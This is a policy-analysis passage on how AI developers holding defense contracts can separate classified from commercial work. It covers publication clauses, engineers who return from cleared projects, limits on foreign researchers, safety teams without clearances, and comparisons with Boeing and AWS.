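The Department of Defense (2013) revised the clause to deal with fundamental research. Under the current exception, a contractor may publish without approval if the agency, the contractor and the people doing the research have negotiated the project's scope, and the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. A lab therefore cannot count on the exception for an unexpected result from a project that was not set up as fundamental research.

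To qualify for the exception, a project must not involve "covered defense information", which includes controlled unclassified information that the contractor receives, develops or uses in performing the contract. Data sets and source code can count if they have a military application and their release is controlled. The exception applies to whole projects, so a single controlled data set could disqualify a study that otherwise used only public text. A lab that wants to publish such a study should negotiate a separate project for it.

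AI developers may also struggle to meet the definition of fundamental research. The clause relies on a 1985 presidential directive, National Security Decision Directive 189, which defines it as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from proprietary research and product development. A lab that keeps its training methods secret from competitors would have difficulty claiming that it ordinarily publishes such work. It would have a better case for a study of how to detect deception in models if it regularly publishes papers on that subject.

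#### The 2025 agreements

Prototype agreements do not automatically include the clause, but the parties can add it. The defense contractor Textron Systems did this in its *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*, which copies the restriction but changes "contract" to "agreement". The Intercept's account of the 2025 AI agreements mentions no such clause. This is only weak evidence that the companies were free to publish, because the government heavily redacted many of the documents.

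A classified contract's security specification places a similar restriction on the company anyway. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company may still disclose that it received the contract, along with the contract's general subject, type and usually total value, unless the agency objects. Anthropic's announcement of its 2025 award gave mostly facts of this kind, such as the two-year term and the $200 million ceiling.

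OpenAI went much further in February 2026, quoting several paragraphs of its agreement for classified networks a day after signing it. Presumably the Pentagon approved this or the agreement allowed it. Either way, a developer with enough bargaining power can publish more than the standard rules suggest.

A clause that the Department of Energy wrote for universities is a useful model for unclassified AI research. *952.204-72 Disclosure of information* (1994) covers nuclear research that could produce classified information, though neither side expects it to. The clause records that shared expectation and requires either side to notify the other in writing without delay if it changes its mind. An AI lab with similar terms could still face a classification decision, but it would be more likely to learn of the agency's concerns before it asked to publish.

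### What cleared staff remember

A lab can control files with walls and reviewers, but it cannot make an engineer forget that a method worked on Secret reports. After returning to a commercial team, the engineer may recommend the same method without saying why. A company may use classified information only for an authorized government purpose. Read literally, that rule forbids the recommendation, because the engineer is using a Secret test result to design a public product. In practice nobody could prove that this happened, and even the engineer may not be able to tell whether the preference comes from the Secret test or from ten years of experience.

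Aerospace companies have still let their defense engineers do commercial work. The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing beefs up jetliner program* reports that after the 787 airliner fell behind schedule in 2007, Boeing moved several executives and hundreds of engineers and technicians from its defense business to its airliner business. The article says the transfers left a deep void in the defense units, which suggests that Boeing thought these employees' experience was worth considerable disruption to its defense work.

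Much of that experience was easy to reuse. One of the executives was an expert in managing parts suppliers, a skill that is useful on any aircraft and reveals little about a weapon. An AI engineer who changes teams may work on the same base model with the same training software the following week, so the old and new jobs overlap much more.

A developer could assign returning engineers to a different subject for six months or a year. Someone who trained a model to read radar images might work on speech recognition, for example. This would reduce the risk and make the company's records more convincing, but it would waste some of the engineers' skills. People who are good at training large models are scarce, and many would refuse classified work if it meant a year away from their specialty.

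### Foreign researchers

The government ordinarily gives personnel clearances only to United States citizens. Permanent residents cannot get an ordinary clearance, even though export control rules treat them much like citizens. In rare cases the government can give noncitizens limited access, but not to Top Secret information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor may disclose classified information to a foreign person only if the contract provides for it and the responsible agency authorizes it in writing.

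AI labs recruit worldwide, so this rule can exclude the best person for a task. If a Canadian researcher invented the training method behind the base model, a less experienced American might have to work out why the model fails on Secret reports. Ordinary meetings also become risky, because a cleared engineer who tells the weekly research meeting "we tried that, and it fails on intercepted messages" may disclose classified information to every foreign employee in the room.

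A lab cannot avoid the problem by hiring only citizens. Federal law generally forbids employers from restricting jobs to citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Such a requirement can justify the restriction for the cleared team but not for the commercial one.

Keeping classified work separate lets a lab's commercial side keep its foreign staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Helping 787 Take Wing* reports that more than 1,000 engineers from foreign suppliers worked alongside Boeing's designers on the 787. Boeing could hardly have done this on a secret bomber. An AI lab that let classified work spread through its offices would lose the same freedom to work with foreigners. The separation mainly disadvantages the foreign researchers, who may be shut out of government projects and the promotions that come with them.

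### Safety teams without clearances

A lab's commercial safety team may never learn about a model's most serious failures, because those happen in classified work. The Intercept recounts that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. His answer does not establish that Claude played any part. But if a model did contribute to such an error, its developer's safety researchers could not investigate it when even their chief executive could not confirm that the model had been used.

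OpenAI's plan to use cleared safety researchers addresses part of this problem. OpenAI says these researchers will also "help improve systems over time", which raises the same question as the training method, because they can improve the public model only with what they are allowed to take out of classified work. The company's February 2026 agreement has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received from Google's and xAI's agreements, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network documents, which may contain one.

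A lab could ask the agency to approve a short list of unclassified failure categories in advance, such as "invented a source" or "ignored an instruction". Every three months, the cleared team would report how many failures it saw in each category. If invented sources rose from 4 to 40 after an update, the commercial team would know what to investigate without seeing any examples. The agency might object that the totals reveal how heavily it uses the model, in which case it could release percentages instead.

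This would not help with a new kind of failure that fits no category. The lab would then depend on a cleared researcher to recognize the danger and persuade the agency to release a description.

### Companies that sell to both markets

Companies have sold to both military and civilian customers for decades, and an AI developer could reasonably ask why it should be any different. In an essay that Spinney (2011) published, the defense analyst Pierre Sprey attributed 60 years of profits on Boeing's airliners to a wall between its military and civilian manufacturing. He was more concerned with keeping the Pentagon's management habits out of the commercial business than with protecting secrets. His essay is an opinion and does not establish that the wall caused the profits, but it is a reminder that separation can benefit the commercial side in ways unrelated to classification.

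Skills have moved between Boeing's military and commercial businesses more easily than secrets have. Boeing built composite sections of the B-2 stealth bomber before it built the 787. The 787 had the first large airplane wing made from carbon-fiber composite, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing shares work, but guards its secrets* (2007). A worker who learned to shape carbon fiber on the bomber could use that skill on an airliner without revealing how the bomber avoids radar. Similarly, the engineer in the hypothetical case can pass on the method but not the reason for it.

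Boeing's P-8 military patrol aircraft is also a modified version of a commercial product, the 737. Boeing assembles the airframe at its 737 factory and installs the military equipment at another site, so the people who build airliners do not have to see the sensors.

Cloud providers keep classified government work apart from commercial work by duplicating their facilities. Amazon Web Services opened a group of data centers for Top Secret work in 2014 and another for Secret work in 2017, both cut off from the public internet. Customers get many of the same services as on the commercial cloud, but Amazon must pay for separate buildings and staff with security clearances. AI developers can now use these facilities instead of building their own. In March 2026, OpenAI reportedly agreed to sell its models to the government through Amazon for both classified and unclassified work (PYMNTS's *OpenAI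 Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships*).

#### Where a shared base model is different

Classified and unclassified work are in some ways easier to separate in AI than in aircraft manufacturing. A developer can copy a model onto a classified network at almost no cost, whereas Boeing needs another airframe for every P-8. The developer can also freeze the copied model's weights and confine all the classified training to an adapter.

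Reporting a fault in a language model can disclose classified information, because the fault often lies in how the model handles particular content, and an accurate description may include that content. For example, a bug report may need to identify a secret code name that causes the model to misread messages. By contrast, if a Navy mechanic finds a crack in a P-8's wing, Boeing can tell its airliner engineers where the crack is without saying what the aircraft was hunting.

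A lab's products also have more in common than Boeing's. An airliner's wing stays much the same for decades, but a lab may replace its base model several times a year, and it wants every useful correction in the next one. The public and the agency both receive products built on that model, so a correction drawn from classified data would end up in both. Removing it later would be harder than it would be for Boeing to remove a sensor, because the only sure way would be to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat the training.

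A lab can prevent this by moving improvements only from the commercial model to the classified one, except for methods that the agency has approved for release. The commercial model will then sometimes keep faults that the lab's cleared engineers already know how to fix.
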